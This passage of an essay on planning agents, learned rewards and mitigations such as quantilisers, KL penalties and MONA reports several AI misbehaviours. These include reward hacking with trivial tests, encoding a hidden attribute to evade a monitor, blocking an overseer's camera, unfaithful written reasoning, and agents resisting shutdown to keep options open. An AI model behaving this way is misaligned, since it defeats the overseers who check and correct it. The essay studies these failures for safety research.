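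Even if all six steps are right, "rely on its world model" in step 4 can mean either searching the model before each action or using it to train a policy that later acts without searching. Millidge says that both kinds of agent need a learned reward, but he thinks this is a bigger problem for planners, which have to evaluate any hypothetical future the world model produces.

Neither kind of agent has to want a high score. The robot, for example, can compare routes because it wants its parcels to arrive. Turner can therefore accept the whole argument and still reject grader-optimisation, as long as "optimising against a learned reward" describes how the agent finds its plans or how developers train it. But the quality of the score still matters, because a bad score will lead the robot to consider the wrong routes, or give it the wrong habits during training, whatever it wants.

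### A robot that searches before each move

Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (Assran et al., 2025) is a good test of the argument because it controls a real robot in places where it has had no training. Assran and colleagues first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video to predict abstract features of the missing parts of a video, rather than every pixel. They then trained a second network to predict how these features change when a robot arm moves, using less than 62 hours of recordings from Droid, a public collection in which people operated the arm by remote control.

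To give the robot a task, a person shows it a picture of the desired result. The planner looks for the movement $a$ whose predicted features are closest to those of the picture:

$$a^* = \underset{a}{\arg\min}\; \left\| \hat{z}(s,a) - z_{\text{goal}} \right\|_1$$

Here $\hat{z}(s,a)$ stands for the features the model predicts after movement $a$ from the current state $s$, and $z_{\text{goal}}$ for the features of the picture. The search uses the cross-entropy method, like the planners Tian and colleagues studied. In the researchers' comparison with another world model, the search tried 800 imagined movements in each of ten rounds, so it took 8,000 imagined movements and about 16 seconds to choose each real one. After the arm made the best movement, the system observed the new state and repeated the search.

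Assran and colleagues tested the system on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a policy that imitates recorded robot behaviour, succeeded in only 15% of trials with the cup and 10% with the box, although it had learned from a much larger collection of robot recordings before the researchers trained it further on Droid. The other world model, Cosmos, which predicts video frames, needed four minutes per movement and never completed either task. These percentages are rough because each comes from 20 trials or fewer.

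The result supports step 4. In a new room, a planner that had learned how the arm moves from recordings of people operating it did much better than a policy that copied the people in those recordings. This does not show that copying must fail, since Physical Intelligence's π0 (2024) imitates people well enough to fold laundry after training on about 10,000 hours of robot data. Step 2 is false for the tasks of a company that can pay for that many recordings, and the planner's advantage is greatest where recordings are scarce.

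Step 5 looks weaker, because nobody trained a reward function for V-JEPA 2, and a picture was enough to specify the goal. The score still depends on learned features, and two pictures with similar features can show different things, such as a cup in the gripper and a cup just in front of it. Pictures also work only for goals that someone can photograph in advance. For moving an object, people gave the robot three pictures in order, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. People therefore did the long-range planning, and the robot planned only the movements between pictures.

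### Policies trained inside a world model

The Dreamer agents use a world model in training and then act without searching it. In DreamerV3, a network learns to predict what will follow from the agent's actions and how much reward each step will bring. A second network, the policy, practises on sequences of about 15 imagined steps that begin from situations the agent has really met. Training adjusts the policy's weights $\phi$ towards

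$$\phi^* = \underset{\phi}{\arg\max}\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{p},\, \pi_\phi}\left[\, \sum_{t=1}^{H} \hat{r}_t + \hat{v}(s_{H+1}) \right]$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the world model, $\hat{r}_t$ the predicted reward at step $t$, $H$ the number of imagined steps and $\hat{v}$ a learned estimate of the reward still to come. (The formula leaves out the discounting of later rewards.) This is the amortised form of the delivery robot's planning rule, with imagined experience in place of real data.

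Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*, trained DreamerV3 agents on more than 150 tasks with the same training settings. The hardest task was to find a diamond in the computer game Minecraft, which requires a long series of steps such as collecting wood, making tools and mining iron. The agents had no human recordings to copy, but received a reward for each of 12 items on the way to the diamond. Every DreamerV3 agent found a diamond within 100 million steps of play, about 58 days at the game's normal speed. The model-free agents trained for comparison got as far as an iron pickaxe, but none found a diamond.

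Dreamer 4 had the opposite mixture of data, with plenty of behaviour to copy and no practice. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on about 2,500 hours of recorded human play. The policy started by imitating the players and then improved inside the world model, where a learned reward scored its imagined attempts. In real games lasting an hour, it made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found a diamond, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, 0.7% of the time. The imitation agents they tested, including one built on a model already trained on images and language, did worse and found no diamonds.

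None of these systems meets all of Millidge's conditions. DreamerV3 could practise for weeks in a simulator, Dreamer 4 could copy people, and V-JEPA 2 had some recordings of the arm it controlled. But DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 show that an agent can depend on a world model and a learned reward without searching when it acts. Step 4 therefore establishes that an agent needs a world model, but not that it needs to run a planner at decision time.

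A policy trained in a learned model can also perform as well as search. The planning system TD-MPC2 relies mostly on search to choose its actions and handles 80 simulated control tasks, such as making a robot walk. *PWM* uses the same kind of world model to train policies, which takes less than 10 minutes per task. These policies act without search and earned up to 27% more reward than existing methods on the 80 tasks. Planners are still easier to redirect, since V-JEPA 2 needs only a new picture for a new goal, while a policy needs more training.

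Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, thinks brains combine planning with learned estimates of how valuable each action is. In Cannell's model, planning mainly serves to train those estimates. For example, a cat that sees a dog across the room may quickly consider jumping on the table or hiding behind the couch. Its conclusions also change how it values similar situations later, so it will need less planning next time.

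A policy that trains inside a model can still learn to exploit errors in the score. In a forum discussion about agents that learn from a critic, one participant argued that an agent would learn to exploit the critic's blind spots. If the critic overvalues blue diamonds, for example, an agent that finds a bucket of blue paint may paint its diamonds. A defender of shard theory replied, as in the AlphaStar example, that an agent that never painted a diamond in training never got credit for it, so it has no reason to start.

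Imagined practice weakens this reply. The policy may be rewarded for painting diamonds in a predicted future, even though the agent never painted one in reality. Dreamer's practice runs are short and begin from real situations, which limits how far they can stray from reality. The learned reward can also be wrong in more ordinary ways. Millidge notes that an agent that starts out badly sees so little reward that its reward model may predict low reward everywhere, and the agent then sticks to the bad actions it knows. An agent that has done well for a long time may predict high rewards even for bad situations.

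### Agents that work for hours without a planner

Language-model agents are now the most capable general agents, and most of them have no separate planner. A program gives the model a task, carries out the commands the model writes, and returns the results as more text. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) estimated the task length at which a model fails half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. The estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, though METR considers measurements above that length unreliable with its present tasks.

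In the discussion *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?*, one commenter pointed out that language models have no planning module, but could not think of a design for a strong reinforcement-learning agent that worked without search. The commenter also expected a system that only predicted human actions to have trouble exceeding human ability. Developers have since trained models first to imitate human text and then by reinforcement on tasks. These models can work for hours without anyone having written a search algorithm for them, which would have surprised some participants in the earlier debate.

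But these agents succeed mostly where Millidge's conditions fail. They have an enormous amount of human behaviour to copy, including the code and explanations of millions of programmers. They can also practise a great deal, because a computer can run a program and check its output thousands of times a day. While working, an agent that isn't sure whether a change will fix a bug can make the change, run the tests and undo it, so it needs no world model to predict the result. An agent in the Moon factory has neither advantage, and trying things out there may destroy a machine that takes months to replace.

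It is also unclear how much these agents plan. Many write out their reasoning before acting, and they often list options, make predictions about each and choose one. OpenAI reported in 2024 that its o1 model solved more maths problems when it spent longer reasoning. Millidge treats this kind of improvement as a sign of direct optimisation. A model might therefore search over plans by writing them out, using its own text to keep track of those it has considered.

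When an agent lists options in its written reasoning, that text may not describe what determined its choice. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, slipped hints to the answer into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. Similarly, an agent could have already made its decision and list options only out of a habit learned from human writing. Studying the internals of models has so far explained only small choices, such as which rhyme to use. Nobody has shown whether an agent in the middle of a ten-hour task represents several whole plans internally, whether it gives them anything like scores, or whether those scores determine what it does.

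An experimenter could partly test whether an agent compares predictions by editing its written plan. Suppose the agent has listed three options, and the experimenter changes the predicted result of its favourite from success to failure. An agent that compares predictions should switch to another option, while one that had already decided would carry on or give a new justification for its choice. Neither result would show what happens within a single pass through the network, where a small comparison could take place without appearing in the text.

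Language-model agents show that designers can make quite capable agents without building a planner. The models may have learned to plan on their own, however, so their success does not show that capable agents can do without planning.

### Whether the agent that searches will win

Some designers might choose not to build planners because planners look dangerous. Christiano thought this would help only if planning turned out not to be an effective ingredient of AI, or if everyone else agreed to avoid it too. He added that similar difficulties must also not arise when agents learn planning internally. If these conditions fail, someone has to find out how to get the benefits of planning safely. The Sokoban networks make the condition about internal planning doubtful, since they learned to form plans without being given a planner.

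Go provides strong evidence that planning can be effective. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reports a rating of 5,185 points for AlphaGo Zero with tree search and 3,055 when its network chose moves alone. On this scale, a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one, so a 2,130-point lead implies that the version with search would win practically every game, at odds of more than 100,000 to one. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and in the control tasks of *PWM*, trained policies did better than planners.

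Researchers also keep improving planners where they used to be weak. Small errors can make it hard to refine a long plan by following gradients through an image-based world model. Psenka (2026) introduced GRASP, a planner that adjusts a plan's intermediate states as well as its actions, so that it can work on all parts of a long plan at once. On long tasks, GRASP succeeded more often than the cross-entropy method or ordinary gradient descent, and found its plans faster. Today's comparisons between searching agents and trained ones may therefore not hold for long.

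Wei Dai made the competitive argument to Turner by comparing two AIs from different developers, one that does its best to find the highest-scoring plan (argmax) and one that doesn't. If the two started with equal resources and ability, Dai expected the second to lose, for example in economic competition. He therefore hoped that alignment would not require giving up argmax.

Turner thought this was backwards, because an agent that tries to consider every plan uses computation to find the plans that would fool it, then needs more to protect its judgement against them. He expected a sensible agent to decide which plans were worth thinking about and ignore large parts of the space. Dai asked whether the agent would still use argmax on the remaining plans. Turner replied that this description left out most of the work of making a decision. He said that he rarely considered more than three plans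 himself, and that the quality of his decisions depended mainly on how he came up with those plans.

Turner is right about a search that lists every plan in the real world, but finding the best plan does not always require listing them all. Suppose the delivery robot's building has 1,000 possible states and every move has a predictable result. The robot can start from the end and work out the best final move from each state, then the best move before that, and so on:

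$$V_t(s) = \max_a \left[\, r(s,a) + V_{t+1}\big(\hat{s}(s,a)\big) \right]$$

where $\hat{s}(s,a)$ is the state that the model predicts after move $a$, $r(s,a)$ is the reward for the move, and $V_t(s)$ is the most reward the robot can still collect from step $t$ onward. Ten steps take 1,000 × 4 × 10 = 40,000 predictions, after which the robot has the best of all 1,048,576 ten-move plans from any starting point. It has wasted very little effort, and if its score overrates one of the plans, it will find that plan too.

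The outside world has far too many states for real agents to consider every plan, so they must leave most plans out. A critic in another discussion doubted that this would protect them from misleading plans. An agent that leaves plans out only to save time has no particular reason to leave out the misleading ones, and an agent that already knew which plans were misleading would have solved much of the alignment problem.

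Cannell objected to argmax for another reason, which was that an agent's estimates of the distant future are so noisy that taking the maximum runs into the optimiser's curse. He thought useful agents would choose by something closer to softmax, the rule that turned the shards' bids into probabilities. To choose among plans, softmax divides each plan's score by a temperature and converts the results into probabilities, with a higher temperature making the choice more random. Cannell argued that because argmax was not competitive anyway, nobody had to choose between competing and being safe.

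Dai did not see how softmax would change the conclusion. A superintelligent AI with a flawed utility function might expect to do much better by ignoring an order to shut down. If the scores of the two options differ by 10 and the temperature is 1, an AI using softmax would ignore the order 99.995% of the time. Dai thought the whole argument could be repeated with "softmax" in place of "argmax". If agents need softmax to be competitive, designers will have trouble giving it up.

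Dai is right about this, and noise doesn't favour softmax as clearly as Cannell suggests. Suppose plans of some kind have true values that average 5, with a variance of 4. A familiar plan scores 8, with an error variance of 1, and a strange plan scores 10, with an error variance of 9. If values and errors are normally distributed, the expected true values are

$$5 + \tfrac{4}{4+1}(8-5) = 7.4 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 5 + \tfrac{4}{4+9}(10-5) \approx 6.5$$

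An agent that corrects its scores for uncertainty and then takes the maximum picks the familiar plan. One that applies softmax to the raw scores, again with a temperature of 1, picks the strange plan 88% of the time. The correction is what helps here, and an agent can use it while still taking the maximum.

Cannell also argued that mistakes in the utility function would matter less when the future is very uncertain. He expects agents with different goals to plan in the same way under such uncertainty, by seeking empowerment, which roughly means keeping as many options open as possible. A small error in the goal would then hardly affect the plan. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, he applies this to altruistic and selfish AI systems and expects their plans to differ little. He concedes that this would not make alignment automatic, but suggests that alignment may be easier than many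 people expected.

The argument seems right about the early part of a plan. A robot that wants parcels to arrive and one that wants highly rated plans will both charge their batteries and learn their way around. But the flaw in the second robot's goal matters later, when the two use what they have gained differently. An AI that seeks as many options as possible also has a reason to resist being switched off, whatever it wants the options for.

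Competition, then, rewards search that is profitable. Millidge argues that an agent can use only as much optimisation as its learned reward can support, because past that point it fits its actions to errors in the reward. A company whose robots get stuck at the recipient's door will lose customers, so it has a reason to correct the score or search less. It has much less reason to do so when a wrongly scored plan makes money and harms someone else. If the planner speeds up deliveries by having the robots push past patients in a hospital corridor, the company will see only that its deliveries are faster.

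## Ways to limit search against an imperfect score

A company has little reason to restrain a planner that makes money by exploiting its score, so any limit has to come from the planner's design. Millidge told Turner that machine learning already has the tools to do this. He called Goodhart's law essentially a case of overfitting, which engineers treat with regularisation, a set of techniques that keep a model from fitting its data too closely. He added that if an AI's uncertainty estimates for the reward are well calibrated, designers could in theory bound how far the learned reward departs from the true one.

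### How far the overfitting comparison goes

In a lecture on training language models from human feedback, the researcher Lambert describes overfitting as memorising training examples instead of learning patterns that generalise. Accuracy rises on the training examples but falls on new ones, much as a proxy reward can rise while the true reward falls. A commenter discussing Gao and colleagues' paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, called overfitting a special case of Goodhart's law. The proxy is the score on a finite sample, and the goal includes doing well on everything else.

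But a reward can be wrong without any overfitting. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that reward hacking, where an agent earns a high reward through behaviour its designers don't want, can happen even when generalisation is perfect. If the office manager really does overrate routes that pass her office, a network that predicts her ratings perfectly in every building will send the robot past her office, and no test against her other ratings will reveal a fault.

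The comparison also fails because a planner chooses its own test points, whereas engineers detect overfitting with held-out examples drawn in the same way as the training data. Suppose a rating network badly overrates one route in 10,000, and its stated reliability is 99.99%, so it is perfectly calibrated on average. A planner that scores all 1,048,576 ten-move routes will still overrate about 105 of them, and it will choose one of those if the errors are large enough.

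Millidge's claim holds for an agent whose uncertainty estimate is accurate for each individual plan, because the agent would discount the bad plans. Turner replied that a wide search also finds the plans for which the uncertainty estimate is wrong.

Bounds on the damage exist, but they are loose. If the learned reward is never wrong by more than $\epsilon$ on any step, and plans last $H$ steps, then the plan $\hat{p}$ with the highest score and the truly best plan $p^*$ satisfy

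$$J(p^*) - J(\hat{p}) \le 2H\epsilon$$

where $J$ is the true total reward. For the delivery robot, an error of up to 1 point per move allows a loss of 20 points over ten moves, more than a quick delivery is worth. The condition must also hold for every plan the search can reach. A commenter on *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* called the best bounds for fully optimising an approximate reward "horrible".

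*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* proposes stopping training early. It represents a policy as a vector of how often the policy takes each action in each state, and a reward as a vector of values for the same state-action pairs. If the true reward lies within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy, and training moves the policy at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy, the true reward keeps rising as long as $\varphi + \theta < 90°$. Training stops when that no longer holds. The paper describes the method as provably safe from Goodhart's law but pessimistic, so it often gives up reward that further training would have gained. Designers also need to know $\theta$, which is hard to estimate without the true reward.

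### Go programs with an exact reward

Millidge's example of successful alignment was Go, where the reward is exact. But Go programs still judge unfinished positions with a learned value network.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested how reliable that judgement is. The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest public Go program at the time. The adversary could query KataGo's network but not see its weights, and training it took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which the researchers estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

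The adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it, but it beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and its estimate often fell only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from game records and used it without a computer's help to beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of games.

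More search helped KataGo somewhat. The adversary's win rate fell to 82% when KataGo searched a million positions per move and to 72% at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. KataGo searches with the exact rules, so looking further ahead can correct errors in its value network's estimates. The planners that Tian and colleagues studied did not have exact rules to search with, and further search often made their plans worse.

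KataGo was trained with an exact reward for the right goal, but its evaluations were still unreliable. In Millidge's favour, KataGo's own search was not aimed at finding the positions it misjudged, and the program is still superhuman against ordinary opponents. But an actor that wants high grades benefits from finding the grader's errors, as the adversary did. Turner doubted that anyone could train a grader to withstand even a somewhat less intelligent actor. In Go, a player weaker than an amateur fooled an evaluator stronger than any professional, although the player had unlimited queries to the evaluator.

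Turner also considered improving the actor and the grader together, so that the actor never gets ahead of the grader. The usual argument for this is that checking a plan is easier than inventing one. He replied that checking stops being easier once the actor knows how the grader works and designs plans to get past it.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar experiment. In each of nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final adversary, trained with 26% of the defender's training computation, won 42% of games even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. A fresh adversary that had seen none of the intermediate versions, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move.

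Two other defences also failed. KataGo's developer added hand-made ring positions to its training, but a new version of the ring attack beat the resulting program in 56% of games at 65,536 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, and that program lost 78% of games at the same setting.

These results support Turner, but they also provide the best reply to him. Each defence increased the computation needed for an attack, and the fresh adversary's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the defender searched 4,096 positions per move. Training against any one fixed attack took little computation. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so Tseng and colleagues think faster ways of finding attacks might eventually produce a robust program. A grader for real-world plans would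 need far more such training, because there are many more ways to exploit it than legal Go moves allow.

### Penalties for disagreement

Designers can estimate uncertainty by training several models and checking where they differ. With $K$ rating networks $G_1, \ldots, G_K$, the planner uses the score

$$G_\lambda(p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} G_k(p) - \lambda\, \mathrm{Var}_k\left[G_k(p)\right]$$

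where $\lambda$ sets how strongly disagreement counts against a plan. Suppose five networks rate the route that scans the barcode and leaves with the parcel at 30, 12, 9, 11 and 8, and rate the courtyard route at 10, 11, 9, 10 and 10. The first route has the higher average, 14 against 10. With $\lambda = 0.1$, its penalised score drops to 7.4, while the courtyard route keeps 9.96 and wins. A harsher version uses only the lowest of the five ratings.

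Thomas Coste and colleagues tested both versions in 2023 using a gold reward model, as Gao and colleagues had. When the language model wrote many answers and kept the best, the penalties practically eliminated over-optimisation and improved results by up to 70%. The penalties also reduced over-optimisation in reinforcement learning, and adding a small penalty for diverging from the original model prevented it without reducing performance.

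The method assumes that the models make different mistakes. If all five networks learn from a manager who overrates routes past her office, they will all make the same error and the penalty will be close to zero. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles of reward models for language reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the members shared some errors. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in the final stage of training.

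The same penalty works on predictions, using several world models instead of several graders. It would probably have missed part of the problem on Wall, since every model trained on the faulty position labels could have learned the same mistake. The extra models also require more computation, and the penalty lowers the scores of good plans that look unfamiliar.

### Staying near a reference policy

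Developers of language models usually penalise departures from a reference policy $\pi_0$, such as the model before reinforcement learning. Training then aims for

$$\underset{\pi}{\arg\max}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left[\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\right]$$

where $U$ is the proxy reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The best policy by this standard multiplies the reference probability of each plan by $\exp(U/\beta)$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. The exponential can overwhelm the reference. Suppose that the reference policy chooses a misleading plan once in a million times and that its score is 20 points above all the others, which score the same. With $\beta = 2$, the trained policy chooses it about 2% of the time, but with $\beta = 1$ it does so 99.8% of the time.

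Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty fails when the score's errors are heavy-tailed. For any target score and any limit on the divergence, however small, some policy reaches that score within that limit but does no better in reality than the reference policy. It behaves almost exactly like the reference, but very occasionally picks a plan whose score is far too high.

The heavy-tailed errors in the earlier comparison of plans followed Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. With those errors, a policy that picks plans with errors above 1,000 in 1% of cases raises its average score by about 15 points, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. If it instead picks plans with errors above a million once in 100,000 times, it gains the same 15 points at a divergence of 0.0003. With normal errors of equal variance, gaining 15 points requires a divergence of at least 37.5.

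Kwa and colleagues also show that when error and true value are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, expected true value grows without bound as the penalty weakens towards zero. They caution that the harmful policies are only one family among those that score well, so training may never find them. In their search for extreme strings, for example, a policy that used the best string 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 from the original language model and gain only about 0.02 in reward.

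Capping each reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure but can create another error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, whose profits really are heavy-tailed. Capped rewards give it no incentive to account for the largest gains and losses.

The penalty assumes that the reference behaves acceptably and that the proxy is roughly right near it. How much the penalty restricts improvement depends on $\beta$, since a strong penalty keeps the agent close to what it did before. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al.) found that in reinforcement learning the penalty worked much like stopping early, with no measurable gain in true reward at a given divergence. It also reports that reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than best-of-n selection for the same amount of optimisation. A divergence limit that is safe for one method may therefore not be safe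 for the other.

### Satisficers and quantilisers

An agent could instead be a satisficer, which accepts any plan whose score passes a threshold rather than looking for the highest score. Turner objected that a random plan predicted to make enough diamonds might still tend to involve building a dangerous superintelligence. He granted that some good plans may reach the maximum if the grader's scores are capped at 1, but he expected many bad plans to reach it too.

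The theorem about thresholds supports him when the target is ambitious. Kwa and colleagues note that keeping only plans above a threshold could model a satisficer that picks acceptable actions at random. If the score's errors are heavy-tailed and the threshold is very high, that agent does no better than one that ignores the score. A modest threshold can still help, because many of the plans it accepts are better than average.

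Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), proposed the quantiliser to put a limit on the harm. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces her idea with an AI that is told to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution $D$ of plans, such as those of human traders. It ranks them by score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, so its probability of choosing any plan is at most $D(p)/q$. If $c(p) \ge 0$ is a cost that the score leaves out, then

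$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[c] \le \sum_p \frac{D(p)}{q}\, c(p) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_D[c]}{q}$$

where $Q_q$ is the quantiliser's distribution. If ordinary trading has an expected cost of 0.001, a quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ has an expected cost of at most 0.1. Designers do not need to know what the cost is. A commenter in *Explained simply quantilizers* considers Taylor's optimality theorem the important part. When designers know only that the base policy's expected loss is bounded, no other method can promise more.

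Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined when a quantiliser's guarantee holds. If the unwritten part of the goal can only subtract from the score, and subtracts $k$ points on average under the base distribution, the quantiliser's expected true result is at least its expected score minus $k/q$. If the unwritten part can add or subtract without limit, only pure imitation has a guarantee. If it can add without limit but subtract only a bounded amount, either imitation or full optimisation has a better guarantee than the quantiliser.

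Carey also trained quantilisers on human play in three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a jumping robot had to travel forward, but the score measured only how far it leaned. The full optimisers gamed the score in all three tasks, and the quantilisers did better than them in each. The quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ also did much better than plain imitation on the jumping task, but the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. One of those was the pinball game, the only task that met the conditions of the guarantee.

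Turner asked what the base distribution and the threshold should be, and whether any fraction $q$ of all possible plans would consist mostly of plans that make real diamonds. Probably none would if the distribution were uniform over all sequences of actions. The best reply is to use human behaviour as the base, or a language model that predicts it and has had no reinforcement learning. It makes more sense to pick the top 1% of a porter's routes than the top 1% of random movements.

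This reply doesn't help with tasks far beyond human ability. If the base distribution produces a successful plan once in a million attempts, $q$ has to be about one in a million, and the bound for a cost of 0.001 under the base distribution rises to 1,000. For the factory on the Moon, there may be no suitable base distribution. Millidge's case for planning concerned tasks with nobody to copy, and quantilisers and reference policies help least with those tasks.

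Repeated choices weaken the bound too. A robot that quantilises whole ten-move routes with $q = 0.1$ raises expected cost by at most a factor of 10. If it quantilises each move separately, the ten factors of 10 can multiply to ten billion. How to train a quantiliser is also an open problem, according to a reply in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation.

### Limiting best-of-n selection

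Best-of-n selection, which samples $n$ plans and takes the highest-scoring one, approximates a quantiliser without special training, as *Explained simply quantilizers* notes. If costs are never negative, the chosen plan's cost cannot exceed the total cost of all $n$ samples, so its expected cost is at most $n$ times that of a plan drawn from the base distribution. Sampling 100 plans therefore gives the same bound as a quantiliser with $q = 0.01$.

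The hard part is choosing $n$. In 2025, Hadi Khalaf and colleagues proposed HedgeTune, a method that looks for the amount of selection at which the true reward peaks. It needs some true ratings. The bound by Aouad and colleagues suggests another way to choose. With 1,000 comparisons and 1% of answers relevant to a given prompt, their limit on improvement stops rising at about 56 samples, so a designer with that much data has little reason to draw hundreds.

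Audrey Huang and colleagues, also in 2025, changed how selection uses the score. They proved that best-of-n suffers from reward hacking when $n$ is large, and proposed an alternative whose guarantee does not get worse as $n$ grows. Instead of multiplying a plan's probability by an exponential of its score, it uses

$$\pi(p) = \pi_0(p)\, \max\left(0,\; \frac{U(p) - \lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ here is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The once-in-a-million plan with a 20-point advantage now has a probability of 0.002% at $\beta = 1$, compared with 99.8% under the KL penalty.

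This rule follows from penalising a different measure of distance, the $\chi^2$ divergence, which averages the squared relative change in each plan's probability and so penalises large increases for very rare plans heavily. If the errors have variance $\sigma^2$ under the reference policy, no policy can raise its average error by more than $\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}$. For the heavy-tailed errors above, whose variance is 3, raising the average error by 15 points takes a $\chi^2$ divergence of at least 75, so the trick that defeats the KL penalty no longer works. The rule still requires a finite variance and a reasonable reference policy, and it limits how much a policy can favour rare plans that deserve their high scores.

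### Approval for each step

The remedies so far limit how strongly an agent selects for a high score. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which Farquhar and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, limits how far ahead training optimises. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action

$$\underset{a}{\arg\max}\; \left[\, r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\, V(s') \right]$$

where $V(s')$ is the reward still to come from the next state $s'$. The agent can therefore learn to take an early step because it makes a later exploit possible. MONA replaces future reward with an overseer's approval:

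$$\underset{a}{\arg\max}\; \left[\, r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \right]$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must judge without seeing what the action led to, so training gives the agent no incentive to set up an exploit whose reward comes in a later step, even one the overseer could never have detected.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and it was rewarded for writing valid tests and for passing them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests that bad code could pass. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

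In the second experiment, a language model summarised loan applications and then decided on them from the summaries alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone. In one example, it described the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English instead of Welsh. Changing the stated nationality greatly reduced the ordinarily trained model's accuracy but hardly changed the MONA model's decisions. The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality.

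The third setting was a grid where an agent had to push one box into a hole, watched by a camera that ended the task. With a long horizon, the agent learned to block the camera with one box so that it could score with both. The MONA agent did not learn this. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to finish the task, but even with a lot of noise, some horizon still gave good results without the exploit.

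The benefit disappeared when approval was based on outcomes. In the loan task, the researchers computed approval by letting a frozen copy of the model make the decision and checking the result. The agent then learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy. The overseer has to judge steps by whether they seem sensible, which limits the agent to strategies that the overseer can understand.

MONA would also stop the robot from standing at the recipient's door to collect the same reward at every step. With MONA, the robot compares only its next moves. Handing over the parcel leads to a state worth about 99 and staying leads to one worth about 97, so it hands over the parcel. The overseer still has to judge states well, because overrating the door by more than about 2 points would keep the robot there.

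MONA reduces performance mainly by preventing the agent from learning excellent strategies that its overseer fails to appreciate. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made such a move difficult or impossible to learn. They recommend MONA only for future systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate, and consider monitoring a better first step for today's systems.

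MONA does not stop an agent from exploiting the score in a single step, for example by flattering the overseer, so designers have to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. Training without an incentive for longer schemes also doesn't guarantee that the agent won't form them.

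## Whether explicit planners pose an alignment problem of their own

Quantilisers restrain an agent by changing how it selects plans, and MONA does so by changing how designers train it. The computer scientist Yann LeCun would put the restraints in the objective that a planner minimises, which he thinks would make planners easier to control than language models. Steven Byrnes, who argued with Turner about graders, expects planners to be ruthless unless someone discovers how to give them better rewards. LeCun and Byrnes are both talking about agents that use a separate world model to search for plans.

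### LeCun's objective-driven design

LeCun described the design in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, and later called it objective-driven AI. He now pursues it at AMI Labs, the company he founded after leaving Meta.

To choose an action, the agent first uses a perception module to turn camera images into an abstract estimate of the current state. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, and the world model predicts the states that would follow. A cost module scores those states, with higher numbers for worse outcomes. The actor adjusts the sequence to lower the total cost, gets new predictions, and repeats until the sequence is good enough. The agent then carries out the first action or the first few.

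LeCun calls the fixed part of the cost module the intrinsic cost and compares it to pain, hunger and other basic drives. He argues that this part must not learn, or the agent's behaviour could drift. The other part is a trainable critic that predicts future intrinsic cost. It acts as a value function in which lower values are better.

In his slides, LeCun separates the task from guardrails, which are fixed costs that penalise unsafe outcomes. The planner's rule can then be written as

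$$(a_1^*, \ldots, a_H^*) = \underset{a_1, \ldots, a_H}{\arg\min}\; \sum_{t=1}^{H} \left[\, C_{\text{task}}(\hat{s}_t) + \sum_k w_k\, g_k(\hat{s}_t) \right] + \hat{C}(\hat{s}_H)$$

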